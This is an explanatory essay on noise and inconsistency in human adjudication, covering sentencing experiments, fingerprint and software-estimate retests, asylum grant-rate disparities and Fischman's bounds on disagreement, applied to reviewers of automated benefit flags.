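In *Measuring Inconsistency, Indeterminacy, and Error in Adjudication*, the legal scholar Joshua Fischman imagines a court with two judges who decide every case wrongly and in exactly the same way. A third judge then joins and decides every case correctly. The chance that two randomly chosen judges disagree rises from zero to two-thirds, and, if the three share the work equally, the share of correct decisions rises from zero to a third. A manager who judged the court by its consistency would want to remove the third judge, even though the other two are always wrong.

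Consistency alone is also too easy to achieve, since a reviewer who upholds every flag is consistent. Weiss, Brennan and colleagues (2009), in *Criteria for performance evaluation*, therefore tested an index that divides discrimination (how differently a person responds to different cases) by inconsistency (how differently they respond to repeats of the same case). Someone who upholds everything shows no discrimination and gets no credit. They regard a high score as necessary for skill but not sufficient, because a person can distinguish cases clearly and consistently on the wrong grounds.

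They tried the index on two tasks with known right answers. Twenty students did mental arithmetic under time pressure, and twelve experienced golfers putted towards a target from nine places. Rankings by the index correlated with rankings by accuracy at 0.46 in arithmetic and 0.68 in golf, so the index captured part of the difference in skill without using the right answers. Closeness to the group's average answer also tracked accuracy well in both tasks. Other researchers have proposed using such a consensus when the right answers are unknown, but Weiss and colleagues object that people may agree on poor answers. Their participants all had some competence at the task, and an office auditing its reviewers cannot assume that they do.

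Reviewers of automated decisions can also agree by following the machine. Suppose the benefits system displays a score with each flag, and every reviewer overrides the flags that score below 60 and upholds the rest. Agreement and retest reliability would both be perfect. The overrides may even be mostly correct, if low scores mark the weaker flags. But the office could get the same decisions by raising the system's threshold to 60, so the overrides add no information. Experiments have measured how far reviewers converge on an algorithm's output when they see it.

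An override therefore adds information only if it helps separate deserving from undeserving claims that the system scored alike. Studies that compare overrides with outcomes, including one of bail decisions, measure this directly. An audit can come closer to measuring it by comparing repeated decisions among files with similar scores. If reviewers agree across the whole queue but not within a narrow band of scores, the score is probably producing the agreement.

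### Four sources of disagreement

Brandt and Cole might disagree about a claim for four different reasons. One of them may have made a random slip. One may be better at reading payslips. They may read the file equally well but differ over how much doubt justifies stopping a payment, which is a difference of standards or values. Or one may know a fact that the other doesn't, perhaps because the claimant rang. An audit with identical files can detect some of these better than others:

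| Source | What an audit with identical files can detect | What else would help |
|---|---|---|
| Random error | Flips, if reviewers read the files twice | More repeat readings |
| Unequal skill | Frequent flips by a careless reviewer, or lasting disagreement | Files with established right answers |
| Different standards or values | Lasting disagreement | Reviewers' reasons, and their separate answers about the facts |
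| Different private information | Nothing, because everyone has the same file | Records of what each reviewer learned in live cases |

Skill and standards are the hardest to separate. A reviewer who consistently misreads irregular income and one who deliberately gives the self-employed the benefit of the doubt could make identical decisions. It would help to ask reviewers how much the claimant earned before asking what they would decide. If two reviewers agree about the earnings but disagree about the payment, their standards probably differ.

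If the rules allow more than one answer, reviewers can apply different standards without making a mistake. Fischman calls such cases indeterminate. If every claim has one right answer, Brandt and Cole made at least four mistakes between them. That minimum falls to three if the rules permit either decision on one of the four claims they disagreed on, and to zero if the rules permit either decision on all four.

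Fischman shows that the same trade-off applies when each case goes to only one judge, provided that the court assigns cases at random. In one of his imagined courts, seven judges with equal caseloads decide in favour of one side in 10, 20, 25, 30, 35, 50 and 60% of cases. If every case has a single right answer, his formula implies that at least 13% of decisions are wrong, because the judges' rates are on average 13 percentage points from the middle judge's rate. If no judge ever makes a mistake, the law must leave at least 50% of cases open, because that is the gap between the highest and lowest rates. Data on decisions are consistent with both accounts and with the mixtures in between, so choosing among them depends on a view of what the law requires.

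Private information, in the strict sense, means facts available to a reviewer but not to the algorithm. Some of it is in the office's files, such as letters and scanned payslips, and copying a file gives every reviewer the same material. If reviewers who work separately, without seeing the system's score, override the same flags, they are probably responding to something in those documents rather than agreeing by chance. It may be a real sign of entitlement or a detail that triggers a shared prejudice.

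Other private information never reaches the copied file. A live reviewer might telephone an employer or hear how a claimant answers a question. An audit removes this information along with the differences it causes, so it may show reviewers guessing about a claim that one telephone call would settle. Fischman describes a related criticism of surveys that ask judges to decide written scenarios. The judges hear no argument from either side, don't have to write an opinion and have no real people to consider. Low agreement in an audit is therefore good evidence about what reviewers can extract from the documents, but weaker evidence about the overrides they make in live work.

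### How much variation is legitimate

Somebody has to decide which differences between reviewers are unwanted. According to The Conversation, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein argue that a system such as a court should speak with "one voice". On this view, a claimant is dealing with the office, not with Brandt. Even if Brandt's sympathy for the self-employed is reasonable, it is noise as long as Cole does not share it, and the office should decide on one policy for both reviewers.

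Fischman gives two reasons for wanting consistency even where nobody knows the right answer. People can plan if they can predict how officials will apply the law, and it seems unjust to treat two equally deserving people differently. Some legal scholars dispute the second reason, arguing that unequal treatment is only evidence that at least one of the two decisions was wrong, not a separate injustice. If they are right, an office does not become more just by making its errors uniform.

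Stephen Legomsky, an immigration lawyer, accepted that consistency matters but asked what would be lost in pursuing it. His *Learning to Live with Unequal Justice* responded to a study that found dramatic differences in how often American adjudicators granted asylum. He considered a wide range of remedies and concluded that it is sometimes necessary to tolerate unequal justice "because the alternatives are worse", according to Washington University in St. Louis' *Repairing the U.S. asylum system* (2008). He particularly feared that politicians would rein in the adjudicators, perhaps by firing those whom officials considered outliers. A count of disagreements could not protect against that, because an outlier can be right, as the only correct judge is in Fischman's three-judge court.

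Part of the variation comes from how lawmakers write the law. A rule fixes the answer in advance, for example by stopping a benefit when income exceeds a set amount for three months. A standard leaves the official to judge something like genuine need. *Explaining the Divergence in Asylum Grant Rates among Immigration Judges* (Keith, Holmes and Miller, 2013) traces some of the disparity in asylum decisions to standards of this kind. Judges must work out what "persecution" or a "well-founded fear" means case by case, and precedent gives them limited help because so much depends on the facts. In 1978, the US Social Security Administration justified a grid of rules for disability decisions partly by saying it would reduce inconsistency. Such rules make reviewers agree more, but they also give the wrong answer in cases their drafters did not foresee. Overrides are most useful in those cases, so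 an office that removed all discretion from its reviewers would have little reason to employ them.

*On Treating Unlike Cases Alike* argues that the maxim "treat like cases alike" is a poor justification for following precedent, because two real cases are rarely identical. Stability and predictability are better justifications, and they can require an official to treat cases alike even though they differ. Foran (2020), in *Against Consistency as a Ground of Review*, warns public authorities against repeating errors for the sake of consistency and wants each case decided on its merits. A noise audit avoids the problem of finding like cases because it uses copies of the same file, but Foran's warning still applies to whatever an office does with the results.

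Canadian courts had to resolve this conflict for the Immigration and Refugee Board, a tribunal with hundreds of members across the country. Its chairperson had designated four past decisions, on claims from Nigeria, Pakistan, India and China, as guides for later cases. Under an accompanying policy, members were expected to apply a guide to similar facts or give reasons for not doing so. The Federal Court (2019) ruled that the Pakistan, India and China guides improperly interfered with members' freedom to find the facts. The court held that the person who hears a case must decide it, and that greater consistency cannot justify sacrificing that principle.

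The Federal Court of Appeal (2020) disagreed and upheld the guides. It held that people affected by a tribunal are entitled to expect that the outcome won't depend merely on who decides their case. It accepted that consistency must not come at the expense of members' independence, but found that the guides had not compromised it. The guides were public and dealt with conditions in a country, not with what had happened to a particular claimant. Members could also depart from them, and declined to apply the India guide in 49% of the decisions that cited it. The Supreme Court of Canada (2021) refused permission for a further appeal.

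Who applies the pressure also matters. Administrative Law Matters' *Consistency in Administrative Adjudication* describes another 2019 case, in which an Ontario court rejected a system where a tribunal's executive chair commented on adjudicators' draft decisions without asking their permission and also made recommendations on whether to reappoint them. Staff who review flags for a benefits office usually lack a tribunal member's legal independence, so the Canadian rulings don't protect them directly. But an office could follow the appeal ruling's approach by giving reviewers a common starting point and requiring a written reason for departing from it. Those reasons would also help an auditor tell whether a reviewer applied a different standard or misread the file.

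A shared starting point can be wrong. The board withdrew three of its four guides, and the appeal court acknowledged that claimants whose cases had depended on a guide the board later withdrew could suffer irreparable harm if Canada had already deported them. Daly, in *Ensuring Consistency in Administrative Adjudication*, thought the court worried too much about this, because a tribunal without guides also refuses valid claims and may more readily grant invalid ones. Whether guides reduce the total number of errors is an empirical question that agreement between members cannot settle, because members who all follow a mistaken guide will agree.

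## Controlled audits in which identical files are judged more than once

Kahneman traces his interest in noise to an experiment at an insurance company. In a 2018 interview excerpted on the blog Conversable Economist, he said the company wrote realistic, routine cases about financial firms that wanted insurance against fraud. About 50 underwriters, who set premiums, read a case and put a price on it. Claims adjusters, who assess the size of claims, did a similar exercise.

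The book by Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein gives a median difference of 55% between underwriters and 43% between adjusters, according to a review in strategy+business, *How noisy is your company?* (2021). These are relative differences, so when two adjusters are 43% apart, the higher figure is 55% above the lower. The company's executives had expected about 10%, which was also the median answer from 828 senior executives in various industries.

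Kahneman's accounts of the results differ. In 2018 he gave 50% for underwriters and about 58% for claims, and in Hidden Brain's *Our Noisy Minds*, a later radio interview, he gave 55% for underwriters. He may have been rounding or speaking from memory. He may also have quoted an average for claims in 2018 and a median in the book, because a few very large gaps can pull an average well above the median, but that would not explain why the underwriters' figure rose. None of these accounts names the company or lists the individual quotes, so outsiders cannot explain the differences or work out how much of the noise was level noise. Every reported figure is still at least four times what the executives expected.

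The cost of the noise is much less certain. One senior executive estimated it at hundreds of millions of dollars a year for underwriting, according to strategy+business, while Kahneman told Hidden Brain that people at the company thought the overall cost was in the billions. The audit could not estimate the cost because nobody knew the correct premium for an invented client.

### Fifty judges and the same defendants

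The sentencing studies are older and much better documented. Marvin Frankel, a judge who complained about unequal sentences in a 1973 book, chaired the group that planned an experiment in the Second Circuit, the federal courts of New York, Connecticut and Vermont. Partridge and Eldridge ran the experiment for the Federal Judicial Center, the federal courts' research agency, and reported it in *The Second Circuit Sentencing Study* (1974).

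Fifty judges took part, including all 43 of the circuit's active district judges. For six weeks in 1974 they received five presentence reports a week. A presentence report is a probation officer's account of the crime and the defendant, which the judge reads before passing sentence. Twenty of the reports came from real cases, after staff had changed the names, places and dates. No judge received a case that he or she had actually sentenced. These are the results for four of the twenty:

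| Type of case | Harshest sentence | Median sentence | Most lenient sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extortion | 20 years in prison, $65,000 fine | 10 years in prison, $50,000 fine | 3 years in prison |
| Bank robbery | 18 years in prison, $5,000 fine | 10 years in prison | 5 years in prison |
| Theft from interstate commerce | 7½ years in prison | 3 years in prison | 4 years' probation |
| Illegal entry | 3 years in prison | 3 months in prison, then probation | Suspended sentence if the defendant left the country |

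These ranges reflect widespread disagreement, not just a few eccentric judges. In the extortion case, twelve judges gave at least 15 years, while another twelve gave 8 years and a $20,000 fine or a lighter sentence. In 16 of the 20 cases, the judges disagreed about whether the defendant should go to prison at all. That disagreement remains in 12 cases even without the five harshest and five most lenient sentences in each. Parole would have shortened the longest terms, but it could not resolve disagreements between prison and probation.

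Partridge and Eldridge then asked whether some judges were harsher than others, and found that only two were consistently severe and one was consistently lenient. They took the 13 cases with the most sentences and ranked the judges in each from 1 (harshest) to 50 (most lenient). A judge who was always in the middle would have an average rank of 25.5, and 29 of the 50 had averages within three points of that. But 26 of those 29 were among the ten harshest judges in at least one case and among the ten most lenient in another. One judge with an average rank of 27 gave the second-harshest sentence in one case and the most lenient in another.

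A rough calculation from Partridge and Eldridge's table of average ranks suggests that level noise, the differences in judges' general severity, accounts for less than a fifth of the variation in ranks. The ranks 1 to 50 have a variance of 208, while the judges' average ranks have a variance of 36. Even this estimate is too high, because averages over 13 cases would differ somewhat among equally severe judges. Removing the harshest and most lenient judges would have done little for consistency, as they also concluded.

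The rest of the variation is pattern noise, but the experiment cannot show how much of it was stable, because no judge sentenced the same defendant twice. Each judge might have had a coherent approach, such as being tough on tax evaders and lenient with drug addicts, and Partridge and Eldridge thought their data were consistent with this. A judge might equally have given the same defendant a different sentence in another week, which they did not count as disparity.

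Ten further cases tested particular causes of disagreement. In two of them, a randomly chosen half of the judges also saw a recommended sentence from the probation office. These judges chose that sentence somewhat more often than the others did, but the difference could have been due to chance, as could any clustering of their sentences around it. The recommendation came from a fictitious chief probation officer, so the judges had no experience of the officer's work on which to base their trust in it.

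In another case, which concerned a heroin seller, Partridge and Eldridge asked 43 judges what they would have done if the defendant had also been addicted to the drug. Fifteen would have changed nothing, five would have reduced the sentence, one would have increased it and twelve would have sent the defendant for observation. Half the judges sentenced an addicted defendant and half sentenced an otherwise identical defendant who was not addicted. The two sets of sentences had much the same spread, even though disagreement about addiction seems an obvious cause of pattern noise. Partridge and Eldridge concluded that settling such issues one at a time would not noticeably reduce disparity.

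### A national survey with sixteen invented cases

For *Sentence Decisionmaking* (Clancy, Bartolomeo and colleagues, 1981), interviewers visited 264 federal district judges across the United States in the autumn of 1979 and asked each to sentence 16 invented offenders. The main analysis covers 208 of the judges. Each case was a card listing seven facts: the crime (bank robbery or fraud), the offender's age, criminal record and role, whether the offender had pleaded guilty, the amount of money, and either the use of a weapon or membership of a criminal organisation. The judges stated how long the offender should actually serve, so they did not have to guess what a parole board would do.

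The average prison term was seven years. The variance in prison terms split as follows:

| Source of variance | Share |
|---|---|
| Differences between the cases | 45% |
| Judges' average severity (level noise) | 21% |
| Interactions, mainly judges' differing reactions to particular cases | 34% |

Clancy and colleagues traced 22.8 of the 34 points to judges who weighed a single fact differently. The type of crime accounted for 11.7 points, because some judges considered fraud far less serious than bank robbery and others did not, and the criminal record accounted for 4.8. The origin of the remaining 11 points is less clear. Clancy and colleagues say that interactions include effects of one case fact on another, which all judges might share and would then not be noise. But their detailed table fits a different reading, in which the 45% already covers every difference among the 16 cases and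 the whole 34% comes from the judges. If only the 22.8 points count as pattern noise, it is slightly larger than level noise. If all 34 count, it is about 1.6 times as large. Both figures may include occasion noise, since the judges saw each case once.

As Kahneman and colleagues explain the result, two judges picked at random would differ by 3.5 years on a case with an average sentence of seven years.

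Level noise was a larger part of the total here than in the Second Circuit. The measures differ, because in a ranking a gap of a month counts the same as a gap of ten years if no other judge falls in between. The invented cases were also much less detailed. A full presentence report describes a family, a work history and the circumstances of the crime, and each detail may affect one judge more than another. A card with seven facts has fewer details that could do this, so a judge's general severity would matter more.

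The cards were so brief that the judges could not easily have misread them, so most of the disagreement must have been about what sentence the facts deserved. When interviewers asked the judges what they were trying to achieve, in 12 of the 16 cases no single goal, such as deterrence or rehabilitation, had a majority. Judges who wanted to keep the offender off the streets tended to give the longest terms and those who hoped for rehabilitation the shortest, although some of these differences passed only a lenient statistical test. The judges named their goals after choosing the sentence, so some may have been explaining a decision they had reached on other grounds.

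Level noise could also be traced partly to judges' attitudes and region, which together accounted for about 40% of the variation in average prison terms among the 116 judges who answered all the relevant questions. Conservative judges gave longer terms than liberal ones, and southern judges gave longer terms than those elsewhere. These differences are noise from the defendant's point of view, because the sentence depends on who hears the case, but unlike carelessness, they would be hard to remove through training.

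### The same person judging twice

Neither sentencing study can detect occasion noise, but researchers in several other professions have given people the same material twice.

*(De)Noise* (Grgić-Hlača, Ali and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier research in which pathologists assessed the same biopsy samples at different times. The two sets of assessments had a correlation of only 0.61. If 0.61 is the pathologists' retest reliability, the correlation between their assessments and the truth can be at most 0.78, the square root of 0.61.

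For *Inconsistency of Expert Judgment-based Estimates of Software Development Effort*, Grimstad and Jørgensen paid seven experienced software consultants to estimate how many hours they would need for programming tasks. The consultants worked through 60 task descriptions in three sessions about a month apart. Six of the tasks appeared twice, hidden among the others. On average, the higher of a consultant's two estimates for the same task was 71% above the lower. One consultant estimated 80 hours for a task and later estimated 30.

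Other writers often repeat the 71%, but a few very large gaps push it up, and the median was 50%. Neither figure is directly comparable with the insurance results, because Grimstad and Jørgensen divided the gap by the lower estimate instead of the average. Dividing by the average, as the insurance audit did, makes their median 40%. A typical consultant's second estimate therefore differed from the first by nearly as much as two claims adjusters' estimates differed from each other.

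The consultants' consistency did not indicate their accuracy. In an earlier experiment, Grimstad and Jørgensen had compared the same people's estimates with the actual time taken. The consultant with the lowest median inconsistency, 11%, had a median error of 81% in that experiment. Across all seven consultants, greater consistency was weakly associated with lower accuracy, but the association reversed when Grimstad and Jørgensen left this person out. Seven people are too few to establish a general rule.

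Fingerprint examiners are the closest of these groups to reviewers of flagged cases, because they often judge candidates that a matching system has found. Ulery and colleagues retested 72 examiners after about seven months, using non-matching pairs taken from difficult searches of the FBI's automated system. The system held the prints of more than 58 million people at the time, so a search could return a stranger's print that looked very similar to the one from the crime scene. An examiner who rejects such a candidate does much the same job as a reviewer who overrides a flag.

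Examiners who had correctly rejected a candidate from these searches rejected it again 90.6% of the time and reached no conclusion the rest of the time. Of the 175 decisions that were originally inconclusive, 47 became rejections. None of the 645 retested decisions in this group became a false match. In a separate check, the examiners responsible for four earlier false matches saw those pairs again, and none repeated the error.

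Fingerprint examiners completely reversed some decisions on prints that came from the same finger. Kahneman was nearly right when he told Hidden Brain that examiners only move to or from "not sure", and never between declaring a match and ruling one out. Of 265 correct matches, examiners repeated 236, became unsure about 20 and ruled out the remaining nine. Of 226 pairs they had wrongly ruled out the first time, they ruled out 68 again and declared a match on 47.

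Most of the inconsistency appeared within hours or days, so it did not come from changes in skill or policy over the seven months between tests. On the preliminary question of whether a print was clear enough to identify somebody, examiners repeated 92.2% of their answers when they saw the same print again within hours or days, and 89.7% after seven months. Examiners could also partly predict where they would be inconsistent. They repeated 92% of the matches they had rated as easy or of medium difficulty, but only 69% of those they had rated as difficult.

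### Noise within people and between them

The software and fingerprint studies allow a direct comparison because the same people judged the same material independently and more than once. The software figures for different people in this table are calculated from the individual estimates that Grimstad and Jørgensen published, and the last fingerprint figure is derived from a ratio that Ulery and colleagues report.

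| Judgment | Same person twice | Two different people |
|---|---|---|
| Hours for a software task: median excess of the higher estimate over the lower | 50% | 100% |
| Whether a disputed print is clear enough to identify somebody: share of answers that differ | 16.7% | 24.8% |
| Whether to rule out a non-matching finger: share of answers that differ | 14.1% | about 20% |

In every row, people agree with themselves more than with others, as expected. But a surprising share of the disagreement between examiners comes from each examiner's own inconsistency. If the repeat readings are independent, the difference between the two columns measures the lasting differences between people for yes/no decisions. On the disputed prints, that difference accounts for 8.1 of the 24.8 points of disagreement. About two-thirds of the disagreement would remain even if every examiner had the same standards, because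 each would still answer differently from one day to the next.

Lasting differences matter more among the software consultants. Their own inconsistency accounts for about 40% of the disagreement between them, measured by squaring the gaps between the logarithms of their estimates. Using logarithms makes a doubling count the same for a short task as for a long one. Some of the other 60% may be legitimate, because each consultant was estimating their own working time, and a fast programmer should give a lower figure than a slow one.

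Ulery and colleagues think that many of the examiners' reversals were borderline decisions. The evidence in a print varies continuously, but the examiner has to choose one of a few categories, so a slight change in how clear a ridge looks can change the answer. A benefits reviewer has to make a similar choice when deciding whether a payslip is convincing enough to override a flag. If borderline decisions are the main cause, discussing standards with colleagues would help with only the smaller part of the disagreement.

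It also affects who should do a second check. From the retests, Ulery and colleagues estimated that examiners who re-examined their own false exclusions months later would catch 70% of them, while a different examiner working independently would catch 81%. A check by the same person would reduce an error rate of 8.8% on matching pairs to 2.7%, and a check by someone else would reduce it to 1.7%. The gain from using another person is modest because most of the benefit comes from having any independent second reading. Another person does better partly because a minority of examiners make a disproportionate share of these errors, so a colleague chosen at random is likely to be more accurate.

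### Would people disagree as much in real cases?

All these experiments took people away from their normal work, and the judges sentenced defendants who existed only on paper. Partridge and Eldridge accepted that meeting a defendant might change a judge's sentence, but pointed out that they were studying the differences between judges' sentences. A defendant who made a good impression would probably receive a lower sentence from every judge. Meeting defendants would reduce the differences only if it made harsh judges more lenient and lenient judges harsher, which they thought unlikely.

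Their argument is stronger for a defendant's manner than for new facts. If a hearing reveals that the defendant acted under threat, judges who had guessed differently about this from the file may well converge. This matters less for reviewers who decide from the documents alone.

A related complaint is that the files contained too little information. Clancy and colleagues conceded that judges might have agreed more if they had known more than seven facts, but replied that people making sentencing and parole decisions in earlier research had used no more than about five factors. The Second Circuit study is a better answer, because its judges had the same kind of report that they used in court and still disagreed about prison in most cases.

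The lack of consequences worried Partridge and Eldridge more. They were sure that the judges had taken less care than they would with a real person, and a few had imposed sentences that the law did not allow. A tough judge may also be harsher when no family will suffer, and a lenient judge may take more risks when no released criminal can hurt anyone. Both effects would exaggerate the disagreement between judges.

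They tested this indirectly. They reasoned that carelessness should matter least for experienced judges dealing with familiar crimes, who could fall back on their usual practice. So they looked separately at eight common types of case and at the 32 judges appointed before 1969. The sentences varied almost as much as before, and in the extortion case they still ranged from 3 years to 20. This makes it unlikely that unfamiliarity caused the disagreement. It is weaker evidence against carelessness, since experienced judges can also rush through an exercise.

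Clancy and colleagues compared their survey results with an analysis of real sentences. In both the survey and actual bank robbery cases, criminal record had the largest effect on prison terms, followed by age, role in the crime and plea. For fraud, the order differed only in the position of age. The judges were evidently not answering at random, but the comparison concerns their average behaviour, so it cannot show that they disagreed as much in court as in the survey.

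Grimstad and Jørgensen paid the software consultants for their time, but the consultants had no other money at stake. Six of the seven said they spent at least as long on the estimates as they usually would, and the seventh was more consistent than most. The task descriptions were also clearer than those the consultants would see at work, which should have made it easier to be consistent.

Some features of the experiments probably led them to understate the noise. Every judge in the Second Circuit study read the same presentence report, whereas in court two similar defendants might have had different probation officers, one more sympathetic than the other. Partridge and Eldridge thought that, overall, using identical reports understated the disparity. A review desk has the same source of variation if the contents of a file depend on which clerk assembled it. Experiments can also overstate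 noise by leaving out procedures that normally reduce it. Judges in the Eastern District of New York had to consult two colleagues before passing a real sentence, but they decided the experimental cases alone. Fingerprint laboratories often have a second examiner verify a result before they report it.

The choice of cases affects the numbers more than any of this. Ulery and colleagues deliberately selected difficult prints. Examiners agreed unanimously on whether a print was usable for only 42% of the prints, and would have agreed more often if the set had included more that were obviously clear or useless. The study's disagreement rates do not apply to everyday casework, although most participants considered the prints representative of it. It is safer to compare how often examiners agreed with themselves and with each other, because both were measured on the same difficult set of prints.

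Clancy and colleagues' choice of cases had the opposite effect on their percentages. Each fact on the cards took one of two extreme values. For example, the criminal record was either clean or showed twelve arrests and four convictions, and the dollar amount was either less than $1,000 or more than $100,000. These extremes made the cases differ more from one another, which reduced the share of variance that came from the judges. With more ordinary offenders, the same disagreement in years would have made up more than 55% of the total variance.

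Partridge and Eldridge had tried to avoid both problems by asking probation offices for cases that would not strike a judge as unusual. The cases covered types of crime that made up 73% of the circuit's defendants, but Partridge and Eldridge did not draw them at random, and they included some white-collar crimes because committee members were interested in them. They therefore warned against using the 16 cases out of 20 to estimate how often the circuit's judges would disagree about prison.

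## Live caseloads of asylum officers, appeal judges and bail magistrates

In ordinary work only one person decides each case, but researchers can still detect some kinds of noise in the records if the office assigns cases at random. Over thousands of cases, every official gets about the same mix of strong and weak ones, so if one official approves far more than another, the difference comes from the officials rather than the cases.

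A lottery also evens out facts that statistical adjustment can't account for because nobody recorded them, such as how convincing an applicant sounds.

The invented benefits office assigns flags almost at random, since each one goes to whichever reviewer is free next. But if Adams works only mornings and the system releases most flags on self-employed people overnight, Adams will see more of those flags than a colleague on the afternoon shift. A fair comparison would then have to be between reviewers on the same shift.

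### Grant rates in the American asylum system

Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag (2007), in *Refugee Roulette*, applied this reasoning to people seeking asylum in the United States. They collected decisions from all four levels of the system:

| Level | Decisions | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Asylum officers | 133,000 by 884 officers, on applicants from eleven countries | seven years |
| Immigration judges | 140,000 by 225 judges | four and a half years |
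| Board of Immigration Appeals | 126,000 | six years |
| Federal appeals courts | 4,215 | 2004 and 2005 |

At the first two levels, a clerk assigns each application to an officer or judge at random. In one regional office, some officers granted asylum to none of their Chinese applicants, while others granted it to as many as 68%. Three-fifths of the officers there had grant rates for Chinese applicants that were more than 50% above or below the office's average. If the average were 40%, for example, their rates would be below 20% or above 60%. In the Miami immigration court, a Colombian applicant had a 5% chance of asylum with one judge and an 88% chance with another.

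Ramji-Nogales and colleagues compared applicants of one nationality within one office. This ruled out two obvious innocent explanations, that conditions differ between countries and that different cities attract different applicants. Random assignment should rule out the others.

Grant rates also differed greatly by the judge's gender, the judge's earlier career and the quality of the applicant's legal representation. The difference by representation is harder to interpret because applicants are assigned to judges at random but not to lawyers, and good lawyers may choose stronger cases.

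Legomsky was responding to this study by Ramji-Nogales and colleagues when he argued for sometimes tolerating unequal justice. They did not want to force adjudicators to meet quotas either, and recommended more training and more independent appeals.

Grant rates can show only level noise, which accounted for less than a fifth of the variation in judges' ranks in the Second Circuit sentencing experiment. If asylum judges are at all similar to the judges in that experiment, most of the noise in their decisions does not appear in their grant rates.

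### Judges in the same court since 2007

TRAC, a non-profit research project, obtains immigration court records under freedom of information law and publishes figures for each judge. It compares the random assignment of cases to judges with a drug trial, in which chance decides who receives which treatment. Its figures show that large gaps between judges have persisted. TRAC's *Immigration Court Asylum Grant Rates Cut in Half* (2025) covers about six years of decisions up to August 2025. In San Francisco, one judge granted asylum in 4.8% of cases and another in 97.1%. In New York, the lowest rate was 2.6% and the highest was 92.4%.

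The gap between the two most extreme judges is a crude measure, because it tends to grow with the number of judges. TRAC's *Asylum Success Still Varies Widely Among Immigration Judges* (2024) lists 50 judges in San Francisco and 79 in New York, but only three in Omaha, where denial rates ran from 86% to 92%. If 50 judges all had a true grant rate of 50% and decided 100 cases each (the minimum for inclusion), chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 22 points, far less than San Francisco's 90. The number of judges doesn't fully explain the gaps either, since El Paso and Tucson had five judges each but gaps of 66 and 16 points.

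TRAC's *Asylum Outcome Increasingly Depends on Judge Assigned*, which covers decisions up to 2016, reports that half of all asylum seekers had their cases in courts where the gap was 56.8 points or more, a figure that better reflects the typical applicant. In 2006 the Attorney General ordered a review of TRAC's first findings, and the courts introduced more training, mentoring and supervision to reduce the gaps. The gaps then narrowed, but over the next six years they widened again by an average of 27% in the sixteen courts that TRAC could compare.

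All this depends on cases being assigned to judges at random. The same report notes that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, had instead studied asylum decisions by adjusting for recorded facts. The agency had no measure of the merits of individual applications, so it could not rule out that some judges had received stronger ones. TRAC can rule that out only where assignment is random, and it acknowledges that courts increasingly give some judges specialised caseloads.

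TRAC's rates cover only cases in which a judge granted or denied asylum, so they exclude abandoned and withdrawn claims. Fischman found that applicants are more likely to abandon or withdraw a claim when they draw a judge who rarely grants asylum. Excluding those claims raises such a judge's apparent grant rate, so the true gaps between judges may be somewhat wider than the published ones.

Recent changes in the courts make six-year averages harder to compare. TRAC's *Asylum Denials Rise to 94% Amid the Remaking of the Immigration Court* (2026) reports that judges denied 94% of asylum cases in June 2026, and that 279 judges resigned or lost their jobs over fiscal years 2025 and 2026. Fewer than half of the judges who decided asylum cases in fiscal 2026 were in office before President Trump returned to power. Of the 130 judges who decided cases throughout fiscal 2021 to 2026, three-quarters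 denied a larger share at the end than at the start, and the increase averaged 33 percentage points. A recently appointed judge who denies 90% of claims may therefore be no harsher than a colleague whose six-year average is 60%. The longer-serving judges' increase is not occasion noise, because policies and applicants also changed. Comparisons of judges should cover the same court in the same months.

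### The range of disagreement behind two override rates

Even when cases are assigned perfectly at random, researchers can learn only how often each reviewer rules a given way, not how often two reviewers would disagree on the same cases. Fischman worked out the minimum and maximum disagreement consistent with two reviewers' rates.

Let p be the share of flags that one reviewer would override after reading all of them, q the share that another would override, and b the share that both would override. The first reviewer alone overrides p − b and the second alone overrides q − b, so:

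disagreement = p + q − 2b

The overlap b cannot be larger than the smaller of the two rates, and at that size the disagreement equals the gap between the rates. Nor can b be less than zero, or less than p + q − 1 if the two rates add up to more than 100%. Therefore:

|p − q| ≤ disagreement ≤ the smaller of p + q and 2 − p − q

Suppose that, over a year, Adams overrides 8% of flags and Cole 20%. They would disagree on at least 12% of flags and at most 28%. The minimum applies if Cole would override every flag that Adams would. The maximum applies if they would never override the same one. This table adds the amount of disagreement that would result if their choices were unrelated:

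| Override rates | Minimum disagreement | If choices are unrelated | Maximum disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% and 20% | 12% | 24.8% | 28% |
| 10% and 10% | 0% | 18% | 20% |
| 50% and 50% | 0% | 50% | 100% |

Two reviewers who each override 10% of flags could disagree on anywhere from 0% to 20% of them, so equal override rates don't prove that the reviewers are consistent.

Fischman compared the votes of two US Supreme Court justices, Clarence Thomas and Ruth Bader Ginsburg, who heard the same cases, so their actual disagreement can be checked against the limits implied by their voting rates. Between 2000 and 2009, Thomas voted in the liberal direction 29% of the time and Ginsburg 62%. Those rates imply disagreement on between 33% and 91% of cases, and they actually disagreed on 41%. This is closer to the minimum than to the 55% that unrelated votes would have produced. But Supreme Court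 justices discuss their cases before deciding, so disagreement among officials who work alone may be further above the minimum.

For a whole office, Fischman averages the disagreement over every pair of judges. He applied this method to 2,593 asylum claims by Chinese applicants in New York in 2003. To keep the judges' caseloads comparable, he left out claims raised as a defence against deportation, because many of those applicants were in detention and their cases might not have been assigned to judges at random. The judges' grant rates still ranged from 2% to 89% and were spread fairly evenly. Two judges picked at random would have disagreed on between 29% and 52% of the claims. Allowing for sampling error lowers the minimum to 27%.

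Fischman then applied his trade-off between error and legal uncertainty to the same judges. If every claim had one right answer, at least 20% of the decisions were wrong. If the law allowed either answer in a fifth of the claims, at least 10% were wrong. All the decisions could be right only if the law allowed either answer in at least 84% of the claims.

These limits also mean that a fall in disagreement can be unimpressive. In June 2026, American immigration judges granted asylum in 5.5% of their decisions. Two judges who each granted 5.5% of the same claims could disagree on at most 11% of them, whatever their reasons.

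An office can narrow the range of possible disagreement by dividing its cases into types. Suppose half the flags concern self-employed people and half concern people who have just moved. Brandt overrides 20% of the first group and none of the second, while Cole does the reverse. Both override 10% of flags overall, so from those rates alone they could disagree on anywhere from 0% to 20% of flags. Within each group, however, one overrides 20% and the other overrides none, so they must disagree on exactly 20%. Dividing the cases sometimes leaves the range unchanged, but never widens it.

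Small caseloads can also make reviewers appear to disagree when they don't. If two reviewers had identical true rates of 10% and each handled 100 flags, their recorded rates would still differ by about 3.4 percentage points on average, by chance. The minimum disagreement calculated from those records would then be above zero even if both reviewers would have decided every flag the same way. Fischman uses a statistical correction for this, but warns that it may be inadequate when caseloads are small and rates are nearly equal.

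### A second judge as a check on the first

Fischman's minimum is zero whenever two reviewers have equal rates. Norris (2017), in *Judicial Errors*, obtained a higher minimum by using data from a court in which some cases go before two judges in turn.

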